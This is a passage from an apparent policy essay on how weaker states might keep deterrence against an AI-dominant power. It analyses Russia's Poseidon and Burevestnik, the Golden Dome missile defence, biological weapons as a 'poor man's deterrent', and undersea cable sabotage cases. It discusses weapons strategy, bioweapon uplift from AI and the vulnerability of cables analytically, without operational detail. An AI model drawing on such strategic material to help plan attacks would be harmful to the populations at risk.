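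AI would probably help even more with finding the people involved. The analysts of 1954 thought that the number of agents limited a smuggling campaign more than detectors did. Agents need money, housing and some way to receive orders, and AI could search everyone's payments, travel and messages for signs of these, much as it might search for a stockpile in the weaker state. Democracies restrict this kind of surveillance by law, but a government that believed there was a nuclear bomb in one of its cities might soon drop those restrictions.

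Old records may be the greatest danger to a weapon already in place. A shipment that looked ordinary when it arrived leaves behind customs forms, payment records and phone data. The weaker state can't go back and correct these, and a better AI system can examine them again years later. Each weapon's yearly chance of discovery would therefore rise as the dominant power's AI improved. If it rose from 5% to 20% after five years, the chance that at least one of the five weapons was still hidden after ten years would fall from 99% to about 77%. It would fall further if the weapons shared a supplier, route or paymaster, because finding one could then expose the others.

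AI would be less effective against a single weapon that arrived long ago, left few records and had only one or two people looking after it. A dominant power could never be completely sure that no such weapon existed, and this doubt might make it more cautious. But a weaker state can't count on that, since its rival may give the possibility very little weight without evidence. A state with a choice would do better to keep its last weapons at home, where their discovery is less likely to start a war, and look for another way past the dominant power's missile defences, as Russia has tried to do with unusual delivery systems.

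## Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik as answers to missile defence

Russia has spent two decades developing two nuclear-powered weapons in case American defences become able to stop its ordinary missiles. Poseidon is a giant torpedo, and Burevestnik ("storm petrel") is a cruise missile. These programmes are the best evidence on whether a state can get round a missile defence and how long it needs to do so.

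### Why Russia wanted them

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small defences against long-range missiles. Each remained exposed to the other's second strike, so neither needed to keep adding missiles to overcome a shield. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty the following June. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue states", but Russian planners had to consider what those defences might become. Russia began developing Burevestnik after the American decision, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*.

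The idea behind Poseidon dates to the 1950s, when Soviet scientists worked on a giant nuclear torpedo but could not fit a reactor into it, which limited its range to about 30 kilometres. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* reports that fear of American missile shields led Russia to revive the plan in the early 2000s. Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon and Burevestnik in a speech in March 2018. Russia's other new projects include a suspected nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

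American defences against long-range missiles are mostly designed for missiles that climb into space. The interceptors in Alaska and California hit warheads as they coast above the atmosphere. Burevestnik would fly far below that altitude, and its reactor would give it enough range to take a long detour and approach from an unexpected direction. It would still have to get past the radars, fighters and short-range missiles used against aircraft.

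Poseidon would avoid air and missile defences by travelling underwater and exploding near a coast or harbour, so only a navy could stop it. It is about 20 metres long, with a claimed range of around 10,000 kilometres. Centrum.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* gives estimates of its warhead ranging from 2 to 100 megatons, and experts disagree about whether it could cause the "radioactive tsunami" that Russian commentators describe. This uncertainty matters little for deterrence, because even two megatons would destroy a port city.

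### What Russia claims and what outsiders can confirm

US intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 Burevestnik tests by 2019, of which only two were even partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen, and radioactivity rose briefly in a nearby city. Russia never named the weapon involved, but the United States said it was Burevestnik, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. The United States and the Soviet Union had both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and abandoned them as too hazardous.

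Putin claimed the first successful test of Burevestnik in October 2023. On 26 October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, reported that one of the missiles had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance and flight time are Russian figures, and Russia's defence ministry released no video. The figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, similar to an airliner's, which is consistent with a cruise missile.

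Gerasimov said this completed the testing. Ten months later, both of the Russian aircraft that track missile tests were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. Analysts told The Insider that this might mean another Burevestnik launch (*Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). More tests would suggest that Russia did not yet consider the missile reliable, though they would not disprove the 2025 flight.

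Outsiders know less about Poseidon's performance than about the submarines that would carry it. Russia reportedly tested a prototype in 2016, and Putin announced another successful test in October 2025. The first carrier, Belgorod, entered service in 2022. The second, Khabarovsk, can carry up to six of the torpedoes and began sea trials in August 2026, as Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. Moscow has postponed Poseidon's readiness date several times, according to Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon*. In May 2026 Putin described Poseidon and Burevestnik as nearly finished, and in July he said that Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty.

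### The defence they are meant to beat

Golden Dome, the planned American national missile defence, is even further from completion. In May 2025 President Trump promised that it would take three years, cost $175 billion and protect the country "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*. The Pentagon now aims for a first version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, at a cost of $185 billion.

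The first version of Golden Dome will mainly connect existing equipment. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a rogue state. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) notes that Trump's order of January 2025 was broader, calling for a defence against missile attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Interceptors in orbit would come later. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The final test, against a missile in flight, is planned for 2029, and purchases could begin in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

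A funding dispute could delay Golden Dome. For 2027, the Pentagon requested only $398 million for the programme through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through a separate bill that Congress may never pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators criticised this arrangement in November and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget instead. The programme's deputy director says work is continuing on the previous year's money, but Guetlein, the director, warned in August that the dispute put Golden Dome at risk.

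Without access to the Pentagon's design, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of that would pay for about 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The system needs so many because a satellite in low orbit is only occasionally close enough to a launch site to reach a rocket in its first few minutes of flight. At the same ratio, the 100,000 orbital interceptors that Pimpale proposes could engage about 130 missiles at once, while Russia has more than 300 on land alone.

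### Insurance or waste?

These figures support the critics who call the new weapons redundant. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* notes the CBO's conclusion that even a $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. If Russia's existing missiles can get through, a nuclear-powered torpedo would add destruction to a war that had already destroyed both sides. Richard Connolly, a specialist on Russian defence policy, similarly thinks it makes little sense to spend billions on stopping Poseidon, because Russia would use it only in a general nuclear war.

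The case for building these weapons as insurance is that if Russia had waited until an effective shield existed, it would have had nothing ready to get past it. Secrecy strengthens this case, because the Pentagon closely guarded its plans for Golden Dome until September 2026 and has refused to brief even the CBO on them. A rival unsure what the United States is building has reason to prepare for more than the CBO thinks is affordable. The argument that the weapons are redundant also holds only if most of Russia's missiles are available to fire. After a disarming strike, even a modest defence might stop the few that remained, so a way round it would be valuable.

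The two weapons make sense as insurance against a future that was remote when Russia began developing them, but they may not have been the best option. More missiles and better decoys would also have helped against a missile shield, and Russia already had the technology for them. Prestige probably also influenced the choice. Russia invited the public to vote on the weapons' names, and its state television uses Poseidon to threaten the West. After Britain allowed Ukraine to use drones for strikes deep inside Russia, the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov called for a Poseidon attack on Britain, but the British government continued to support Ukraine. The threat gave Russia little leverage in this dispute because carrying it out would make sense only in a war for national survival.

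Russia built Poseidon and Burevestnik because it feared an American missile shield, but the weapons may have strengthened the case for a larger one. The Atlantic Council article gives advanced cruise missiles and other new Russian and Chinese weapons as reasons for building Golden Dome.

### Getting past the defence after surviving the attack

An unusual delivery system improves only one factor in the earlier test, the chance that a launched weapon reaches its target. It does not protect the weapon before launch. The table compares the 20 hidden weapons of the worked example with forces whose weapons always reach their targets once launched. As before, each hiding place has a 5% chance of escaping the search. The calculations assume that there is no common-mode failure and that the order to retaliate is certain.

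| Force | Separate hiding places | Chance of getting through defences | Chance that at least one weapon arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ordinary weapons | 20 | 20% | 18% |
| 20 weapons that avoid the defences | 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 30 Poseidons on four submarines | 4 | 100% | 19% |
| 12 Poseidons on two submarines | 2 | 100% | 10% |

The third row is Russia's reported plan. Even if nothing could stop the 30 torpedoes, they would do hardly better than 20 ordinary weapons in separate places, because an attacker needs to find only the four submarines carrying them. A successful Poseidon attack might do more damage, since several torpedoes could arrive together. Submarines at sea may also be much harder to find than a 5% chance of escape implies. If each had a 30% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of the four survived would be 76%. But in that case Russia's ordinary missile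 submarines would probably survive too, and a breakthrough in undersea sensing could expose both kinds.

Poseidon could avoid this weakness if Russia sent it out before a war. William Alberque, a former arms control official, suggests that it could in theory remain at sea for long periods, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. Russia would then have an armed, nuclear-powered vehicle in the ocean with no crew. An enemy might find or capture it, and because communications would be poor, Moscow might struggle to send it an order or call it back.

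Burevestnik's launchers could be easier to find. In 2024 two American researchers used commercial satellite images to identify what they believed was a launch site under construction beside a store of nuclear warheads. If private citizens could find it years before the missile was ready, an AI-dominant power would know where to strike.

Both weapons would also be exposed to enemy defences for a long time after launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Burevestnik reportedly flew for 15 hours on its test flight, and Poseidon would need between three and four days to cover 10,000 kilometres at its claimed top speed of 110–130 kilometres an hour. Retaliation can still deter if it arrives days late, but a longer journey gives the defender more time to find the weapon.

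Burevestnik depends on not being tracked. Flying low hides it behind the Earth's curvature from distant ground radars, but not from sensors looking down. Golden Dome includes a space-based system for tracking moving aircraft and missiles. *Gen. Michael Guetlein* (Edwards, 2026) lists this system among the capabilities the Pentagon wants sooner. The missile may also leave a radioactive trail. Once found, it would be a fairly slow target, and Ukraine has shot down many Russian cruise missiles of similar speed. A dominant power could have fighters waiting along its route.

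Poseidon might remain effective for longer, because seawater blocks most sensors and its claimed diving depth of over a kilometre would put it beyond the reach of crewed submarines. However, Western experts disagree about how quiet it is, and high speed could make it loud enough for NATO's sonars to detect. Travelling slowly would reduce the noise but lengthen the journey. Stopping it would still be harder than detecting it, because the defender would need an interceptor fast enough to catch it or weapons already in place near its target. The United States has had little reason to build such defences so far. A country with many cheap underwater drones could protect its main ports first, but protecting an entire coast would be much harder.

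### Whether a weaker state could build a counter in time

Burevestnik has taken up to 25 years and was apparently still in testing in 2026. The submarine Khabarovsk took 14 years from order to first sea trials. Pimpale estimated that a state with a large AI lead could build a first-strike capability in two to five years. To match even the five-year figure, Russia would have had to start on the same day as its enemy, build the submarine almost three times as fast as it did, and develop the missile about five times as fast.

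Another state could develop such weapons faster than Russia did. Russia faced no urgent threat, since the shield it feared never appeared, and its shipyards were busy with other submarines. A frightened government could spend more, accept greater risks and use AI to shorten the design work, even if its models were a few years behind. But AI would save less time on building reactors, testing them safely and fitting them into a hull, and most weaker states would start without Russia's long experience of nuclear submarines and missiles. Even Russia has struggled with the Sarmat, a much more conventional intercontinental missile, which had only two confirmed successful tests by November 2026, according to UNN's *Russia may have secretly tested the "Sarmat" nuclear missile*.

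North Korea's underwater nuclear drone, Haeil, gives some indication of what a country poorer than Russia can build. North Korea announced the drone in 2023 and claimed that one had travelled 1,000 kilometres, though South Korea's military suspected it was exaggerating. Even if the claim is true, the drone could threaten ports in South Korea and parts of Japan but not the American mainland.

A weaker state would have some warning of a defence that depended on thousands of satellites, but little or none if better software improved existing sensors. If it waited for proof of such an improvement, it would almost certainly be too late to field a new nuclear-powered weapon. It would do better to build extra missiles and decoys or adapt its existing delivery systems, and would need to start while its deterrent still worked.

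## Biological weapons as a poor man's deterrent

Russia has needed up to 25 years to develop its nuclear-powered weapons, and most weaker states could not build them at all. Biological weapons require much less money and industry. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) cites a 1993 estimate by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that more than 100 states could develop them. For this reason, people have often called them a "poor man's atomic bomb". At worst, a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear explosion, but the threat of a biological attack might not deter as well.

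### Where the phrase comes from

In November 1945 an official report warned the US secretary of war that many countries, large and small, could develop biological weapons without vast expense. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) recounts that a book reviewer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was already criticising the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" in 1949. The phrase became more common in the 1960s, after Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen, and in the 1980s American officials applied it to both chemical and biological weapons. They warned that as many as two dozen countries, most of them poor, had such weapons or were seeking them.

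During the Cold War, only the United States and the Soviet Union tried to build biological weapons that could kill on a nuclear scale. Both were nuclear powers, so the largest programmes do not fit the phrase "poor man's deterrent". Poorer states often had smaller aims. Rhodesia, for example, wanted chemical and biological weapons for assassinations and for fighting insurgents.

### Martin against Koblentz

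The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons were poorly suited to the battlefield but could deter attacks on a state's vital interests, even by a major power. She accepted that their effects were harder to predict than those of nuclear weapons, but she thought the possible damage was so great that even a small chance of successful retaliation should be enough to deter an attack. Because many more states could acquire biological weapons than nuclear ones, she thought their spread might change international politics as much as nuclear weapons had.

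Koblentz replied that a deterrent has to offer an assured ability to retaliate, and that biological weapons can't provide one. Scientists have measured the effects of nuclear explosions in detail, but nobody has comparable experience of biological attacks. An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by choosing the time and place, but a state that has just suffered a disarming attack may not be able to choose either. The target of biological retaliation can also protect itself with vaccines, masks and medicines. These defenses give the weaker state a strong reason to keep its weapons secret, but a secret weapon can't support a threat. Koblentz accepts that biological weapons might deter a biological attack or supplement a state's other deterrents.

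Furmanski (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from the American programme, which ran from 1942 to 1969. The Chemical Corps sponsored it, but the rest of the armed services showed little enthusiasm because they could not rely on the weapons to work when and where they needed them. Furmanski also distrusts the most alarming casualty estimates, because they usually describe the worst case and the people who produced them often depended on officials taking the danger seriously.

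Koblentz is right that a weaker state could not be confident that such a weapon would work. But the dominant power could not be confident that it would fail, so Avery Goldstein's argument about first-strike uncertainty might apply here too. However, the dominant power can reduce its doubt by preparing for an outbreak, for example through vaccination, and it has no comparable protection against a nuclear explosion.

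The dispute resumed in 2015, after the researcher Seth Baum suggested that non-contagious biological weapons might fill part of the role of nuclear weapons without risking a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Gronvall (2015), in *The biological weapons ban increases US security*, objected that this would break American and international law and make the United States less secure. Baum replied in *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he had not meant a state must choose one weapon, and that it could combine several, including a small nuclear arsenal. This would not help a state whose nuclear arsenal an enemy had just destroyed.

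### Do states use them as substitutes?

If biological weapons were a poor man's atomic bomb, states without nuclear weapons should want them most. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) tested this with data on which states had sought or possessed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000, including 16 that had pursued biological weapons and 11 that had possessed them. States that sought one kind of weapon tended to seek the others too, so at that stage the weapons looked like complements. Once states had nuclear weapons, however, they became less interested in the other kinds and sometimes gave them up. Horowitz and Narang took this as support for the idea that biological and chemical weapons serve as substitutes for nuclear ones.

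Poor Toulabi found a serious problem with that inference. In Horowitz and Narang's data, five of the nine nuclear powers already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones. These five could not begin seeking weapons they already had, so their not doing so is no evidence that nuclear weapons were enough for them. Poor Toulabi also found that the file used for the statistics omitted some of the cases listed in the article. A rebuilt dataset contained only six states with biological weapons in the same period. From this dataset, Poor Toulabi concluded that neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons had a statistically significant effect on whether a state pursued chemical or biological weapons.

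In the simpler of Poor Toulabi's two models, states seeking nuclear weapons began to pursue biological ones at about 2.6 times the rate of other states, a statistically significant difference. After Poor Toulabi allowed for factors such as wealth and alliances, the figure fell to about 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. States with a nuclear-armed ally began to pursue biological weapons at about 0.4 times the rate of other states, which is consistent with some states turning to these weapons because they lacked nuclear protection. None of these results is very secure, because there are so few cases. Neither dataset includes a state that lost its nuclear deterrent to a stronger enemy, so both are weak evidence of what such a state would do.

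### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969. American officials thought their nuclear and conventional forces made such weapons unnecessary, and worried that other countries could acquire them too easily. The economist Thomas Schelling called them "ridiculous weapons" that nobody wanted, but the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme in secret despite signing the convention.

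This programme could deter very little, because the Soviet government could not threaten to use weapons that it denied having. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the agency in charge of research and development, followed him to the West in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

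The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it did not need biological ones to deter an attack and may have wanted them for fighting a war. The American scholar John Steinbruner suggested that Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken Western Europe's cities before occupying them, and secrecy would have helped with that. The Soviet case can't show whether an openly declared programme would have deterred an attack.

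### Iraq in 1991

Iraq came closer to preparing residual retaliation. During the Gulf War it kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The missile commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Koblentz notes that Israel and the United States did not know about these orders until Iraqi officials revealed them in 1995. The orders therefore could not discourage a nuclear attack or an attempt to cut off the leadership. The coalition bombed Iraq's communications throughout the war without knowing that this might set off the retaliation.

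Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and before the 1991 Gulf War Western governments suspected that it also had biological ones. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam Hussein believed these weapons had stopped the coalition from advancing on Baghdad. American leaders gave other reasons for stopping, mainly that their mandate was to free Kuwait and that they did not want to occupy Iraq. These reasons are enough to explain the decision, though fear of the weapons may have reinforced them. The weapons did not stop the coalition from bombing Iraq for weeks or destroying much of its army.

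Others argue that the United States deterred Iraq. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam that Iraq would pay a terrible price if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use the weapons, but it did set fire to hundreds of oil wells, so the warning did not deter everything it covered. James Baker, the US secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately let the Iraqis think the response might be nuclear, although Bush had already decided against using nuclear weapons.

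Iraq's secret orders suggest a simpler explanation. Iraq was keeping the missiles in case an attack threatened the regime's survival, and the coalition stopped before that happened. If so, Iraq's restraint is little evidence of whether either side's threats had worked.

North Korea may have made a similar mistake in the late 1960s. It reportedly acted more aggressively towards the United States because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong response. But the United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. North Korea then moderated its behaviour.

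### How the threat fares on the test

Biological weapons do best on the first factor in the test, the chance of surviving a search. A weapons programme uses much the same skills and equipment as civilian medicine, which helped Iraq hide its programme from inspectors. But an enemy can weaken a biological weapon without finding it, whereas it must locate hidden nuclear bombs to destroy them. Someone who knows which diseases a state has prepared can tell its enemy which vaccines and medicines to stockpile. Pasechnik and Alibek both had this kind of knowledge, and disclosing it would be another common-mode failure.

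Retaliation that takes days or weeks to take effect can still deter, as with Poseidon, but the delay in a biological attack gives the victim time to treat people before they fall ill. During the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, for example, the authorities recognised the danger immediately in one Senate office building and gave antibiotics to everyone exposed, and according to Furmanski none of them became ill. At two postal centres they recognised it later, and seven people became ill, two of whom died. No further cases appeared among postal workers once treatment had begun. These attacks were small, however, and a much larger one could exhaust supplies of medicine and overwhelm hospitals.

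Suppose the dominant power thinks that a biological attack would have a 10% chance of doing damage worth 100 and a 30% chance of doing damage worth 10, and would otherwise do almost none. The expected damage is 13. If it sees a 50% chance that the weapons survive and someone orders their use, its expected loss is 6.5. This would deter an invasion worth 5, as Martin would expect. But if it could prevent 80% of the damage by preparing, its expected loss would fall to 1.3 and the invasion would go ahead, as Koblentz would expect. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how well the dominant power can prepare.

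An order to use the weapons would also be hard to give, because a contagious disease might spread to the weaker state's own people. They would be at risk even before a war, since scientists have to work with dangerous material for years. The Sverdlovsk outbreak, which came from a military laboratory, killed more than 60 Soviet citizens in peacetime. Neutral countries would also have reason to fear an epidemic, and might help the dominant power find the weapons. A state could avoid some of these problems by choosing a disease that does not spread between people, but the weapons would then do less damage and the threat would be less frightening.

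The legal ban makes an open threat risky. If a member of the 1972 convention threatened to use biological weapons, it would be admitting to a violation and giving its enemy a justification for war. It could withdraw legally with three months' notice, but this would warn its enemy to start preparing. Poor Toulabi found that members began to pursue biological weapons at about a fifth the rate of other states. This may be partly because states that want such weapons are less likely to join. The Soviet Union also joined but cheated. Koblentz thinks that a state under attack would usually avoid using biological weapons for fear of losing its allies, but notes that a state expecting no outside help might feel less constrained. A country facing conquest by an AI-dominant power might well be in that position.

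A weaker state that used biological weapons would risk nuclear retaliation, a greater danger to it than legal condemnation. The dominant power would still have its nuclear weapons, while the weaker state would have lost nearly all of its own and could not answer a nuclear strike. The dominant power might not need to threaten this explicitly, since an ambiguous warning like the one James Baker gave Iraq in 1991 may be enough to make the weaker state's generals hesitate.

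A weaker state might also suffer retaliation for an epidemic it did not cause. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that governments might mistake natural outbreaks for attacks, risking nuclear escalation. The risk of mistaken retaliation would be greatest for a state that had openly threatened to use biological weapons in retaliation.

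### What AI adds to the threat

The direct evidence that AI helps people with dangerous biological work is mixed. In a randomized trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main outcome between those with AI models from mid-2025 and those without.

A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. If the researchers had split the novices into two equal groups and 10% had succeeded without AI, about 27% would have had to succeed with it for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models tested are also more than a year old, and current ones are considerably more capable.

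A state can employ trained scientists, so novices are not the most relevant group. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product and does not measure how much a government laboratory would gain, but it suggests that the trial's result is a poor guide to what a state could do. Safeguards on commercial models would also constrain a state less than a private user, since the state could train its own model or modify an open one.

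AI might therefore increase the damage a biological weapon could do and the number of states able to build one. It would do less to solve the problems that kept the Soviet and Iraqi programmes from deterring enemies. The Soviet Union already employed thousands of specialists, and more expertise would not have let it threaten an enemy with weapons it denied having.

### Who gets protected first

AI could also help defenders by detecting unusual patterns of illness sooner and speeding up the design of vaccines and medicines. Koblentz estimated in 2004 that a new vaccine against biological weapons would take eight to ten years to develop and cost $300–400 million, but in the COVID-19 emergency companies produced vaccines in less than a year. AI might shorten the design stage further, but the defender would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

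The United States has vaccinated people quickly before, but it has not always reached the people it intended to. In 1976 it immunized 40 million people against swine flu in three months. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it began vaccinating soldiers and health workers against smallpox. By late 2003 the armed forces had vaccinated more than 500,000 personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of a planned 440,000 civilians had received the vaccine. A dominant power could probably protect its soldiers and leaders well before it protected its whole population. Whether a biological threat still deterred it would then depend on how much its leaders cared about the people who were not yet protected.

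An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that advanced states can limit the damage from a biological attack by a less sophisticated adversary. A large lead in AI would increase this advantage. The dominant power would have the earliest warning, the newest medicines and the factories to make them, while the weaker state might have lost many of its hospitals in the war. If a contagious disease reached both countries equally, and the dominant power could prevent 80% of the harm but the weaker state none of it, the weaker state would suffer five times as much harm per person. The dominant power could also offer its medicines to neutral countries, which would reduce their losses and give them a reason to take its side.

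These defences would arrive gradually. If AI made biological weapons more dangerous before the dominant power had stockpiled enough medicine, a biological threat might deter it for a few years. The threat would weaken as the stockpile grew.

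## Attacks on undersea cables and satellites

A weaker state that could no longer threaten its enemy's cities might still threaten the undersea cables and satellites that carry its enemy's data. Almost any large ship can damage a cable, and several governments can jam or destroy satellites. Because such attacks kill few people directly, a government would find them easier to order than biological or nuclear retaliation, but the threat of them is also less frightening.

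### What the cables carry

Undersea cables carry over 99% of the data that passes between continents, according to the ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies. There are around 600, including planned ones, and most are about as thick as a garden hose. The ICPC, an industry body, puts their total length at about 1.7 million kilometres in 2025, up from 1 million in 2014. Satellites cannot replace the cables, as the research firm TeleGeography told the US Congress.

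The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) counts 150–200 undersea cable faults a year, 70–80% of them caused by accidents, mainly involving fishing gear and anchors. Users seldom notice a single break because operators reroute the traffic.

To repair a cable, a ship hauls it to the surface, cuts out the damaged stretch and splices in a new one. In Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables*, Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, head of US naval intelligence, says this usually takes one to three days in water shallower than 1,500 metres, but that the average repair in 2024 took 51 days. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* puts the wait before a repair begins at over 50 days, up from under 20 in 2012. The two figures probably describe the same delay, which comes mostly from permits, bad weather and a shortage of ships. Only about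 20 ships in the world work mainly on repairs.

That fleet can handle three or four faults a week, but a large attack would overwhelm it. If an enemy cut 100 cables at once and each repair took a ship ten days, including the voyage, 20 ships would need 50 days to repair them all, even if every ship were available and none had to wait for permits.

Repair ships also have to work safely. Britain's first act of war in 1914 was to cut Germany's cables in the North Sea, and Germany could not repair them until the war ended. But Britain had the stronger navy. A weaker state that had just lost most of its forces might manage to cut cables, but it would struggle to keep repair ships away except near its own coast.

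### What investigators found in the Baltic and around Taiwan

Ships repeatedly damaged cables in the Baltic Sea and around Taiwan between 2023 and 2026, and governments often suspected Russia or China. The table shows what investigators and courts concluded in ten of the best-known cases.

| Date and place | Damage | Conclusion about intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023, Taiwan's Matsu Islands | both cables to the islands | Taiwan suspected two Chinese ships but had no proof of intent |
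| October 2023, Gulf of Finland | a gas pipeline and telecoms cables | China blamed a storm; Hong Kong later charged the ship's captain with criminal damage |
| November 2024, Baltic Sea | two telecoms cables | a Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence against the Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3* |
| December 2024, Gulf of Finland | a power cable and four telecoms cables | a Finnish court saw negligence by the tanker *Eagle S*; an appeal court sent the case back for trial |
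| January 2025, Sweden to Latvia | one telecoms cable | a Swedish prosecutor ruled it an accident |
| February 2025, Taiwan to Penghu | one telecoms cable | a court found that the Chinese captain acted deliberately |
| October 2025, Matsu Islands | one telecoms cable | a court found negligence |
| December 2025, Gulf of Finland | two telecoms cables | a court found that two of the crew of the *Fitburg* acted deliberately |
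| January 2026, Lithuania to Latvia | one telecoms cable | police found no link to the ship they inspected |
| March 2026, Taiwan's Dongyin Island | one telecoms cable | prosecutors had too little evidence to charge the captain |

Courts found deliberate damage in only two of the ten cases, and did not publicly establish in either case that a government had ordered it. Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026) covers most of the European cases, but two Finnish rulings had made it out of date by the end of that year.

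The *Fitburg* ruling of November 2026 is the stronger evidence of sabotage. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* reports that the ship, on its way from St Petersburg to Israel, dragged its anchor over about 130 kilometres of seabed, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaging only two of the cables. The court concluded that the captain and the bosun must have known the anchor was down, and the bosun helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finnish authorities made contact. The captain received three and a half years in prison and intends to appeal. The article does not connect either man to an order from Moscow.

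The *Eagle S* case shows how much a country's power to prosecute can depend on where the damage happens. The first court held that the break was negligence in international waters, which left any trial to the Cook Islands, where the tanker was registered, or to the officers' home countries. The appeal court disagreed in August 2026 because Finland had suffered the effects. By then, the three officers had left the country (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

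Taiwan has also struggled to tell sabotage from carelessness. The captain convicted over the Penghu cable had ordered his crew to anchor in a clearly marked no-anchoring zone, according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan Orders Jailed Chinese Captain to Pay $560,000 for Damages to Cable* (2026). He called it simple negligence, but the court sentenced him to three years. The fishing captain in the October 2025 case had caught his nets on an abandoned anchor, which damaged the cable. He was fined less than $11,000 and deported, according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan Fines and Deports Fishing Boat Captain Who Damaged Subsea Cables* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the Dongyin case because the captain had contacted the cable's operator before starting work, according to CNA's *台馬3號海纜損壞案 工作船長罪嫌不足連江地檢不起訴* (2026).

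The damage was mostly modest. After the cuts of December 2025 and January 2026, the Swedish operator Arelion expected to restore its three severed cables within days to two weeks, according to gCaptain's *Latvia Finds No Link Between Ship and Baltic Cable Breach* (2026). The Finnish operator Elisa said the damage had not affected its service. Places with few other connections suffered more. The 2023 cuts left about 14,000 people on the Matsu Islands with a slow microwave link for some 50 days. ABC Color's *Tribunal de apelación de Finlandia ordena reabrir el juicio contra el petrolero* (2026) reports that the *Eagle S* disabled a power connection for six months and caused at least €60 million in repair costs. Any government would accept far greater losses than these to win a war.

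### Iran's threats to cables in 2026

Iran did not attack the undersea cables at the height of its war with the United States and Israel, although it struck data centres in the Gulf. *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Maccioni, 2026) reported in April that the cables were still intact and that Iran had just described those in the Strait of Hormuz as a weak point for the region.

The threats became much more explicit in October, after the main fighting had stopped. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables if the United States and Israel attacked again, according to NDTV's *Don't Play With Fire*. One of them said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. A senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards spoke publicly of seven cables under the strait.

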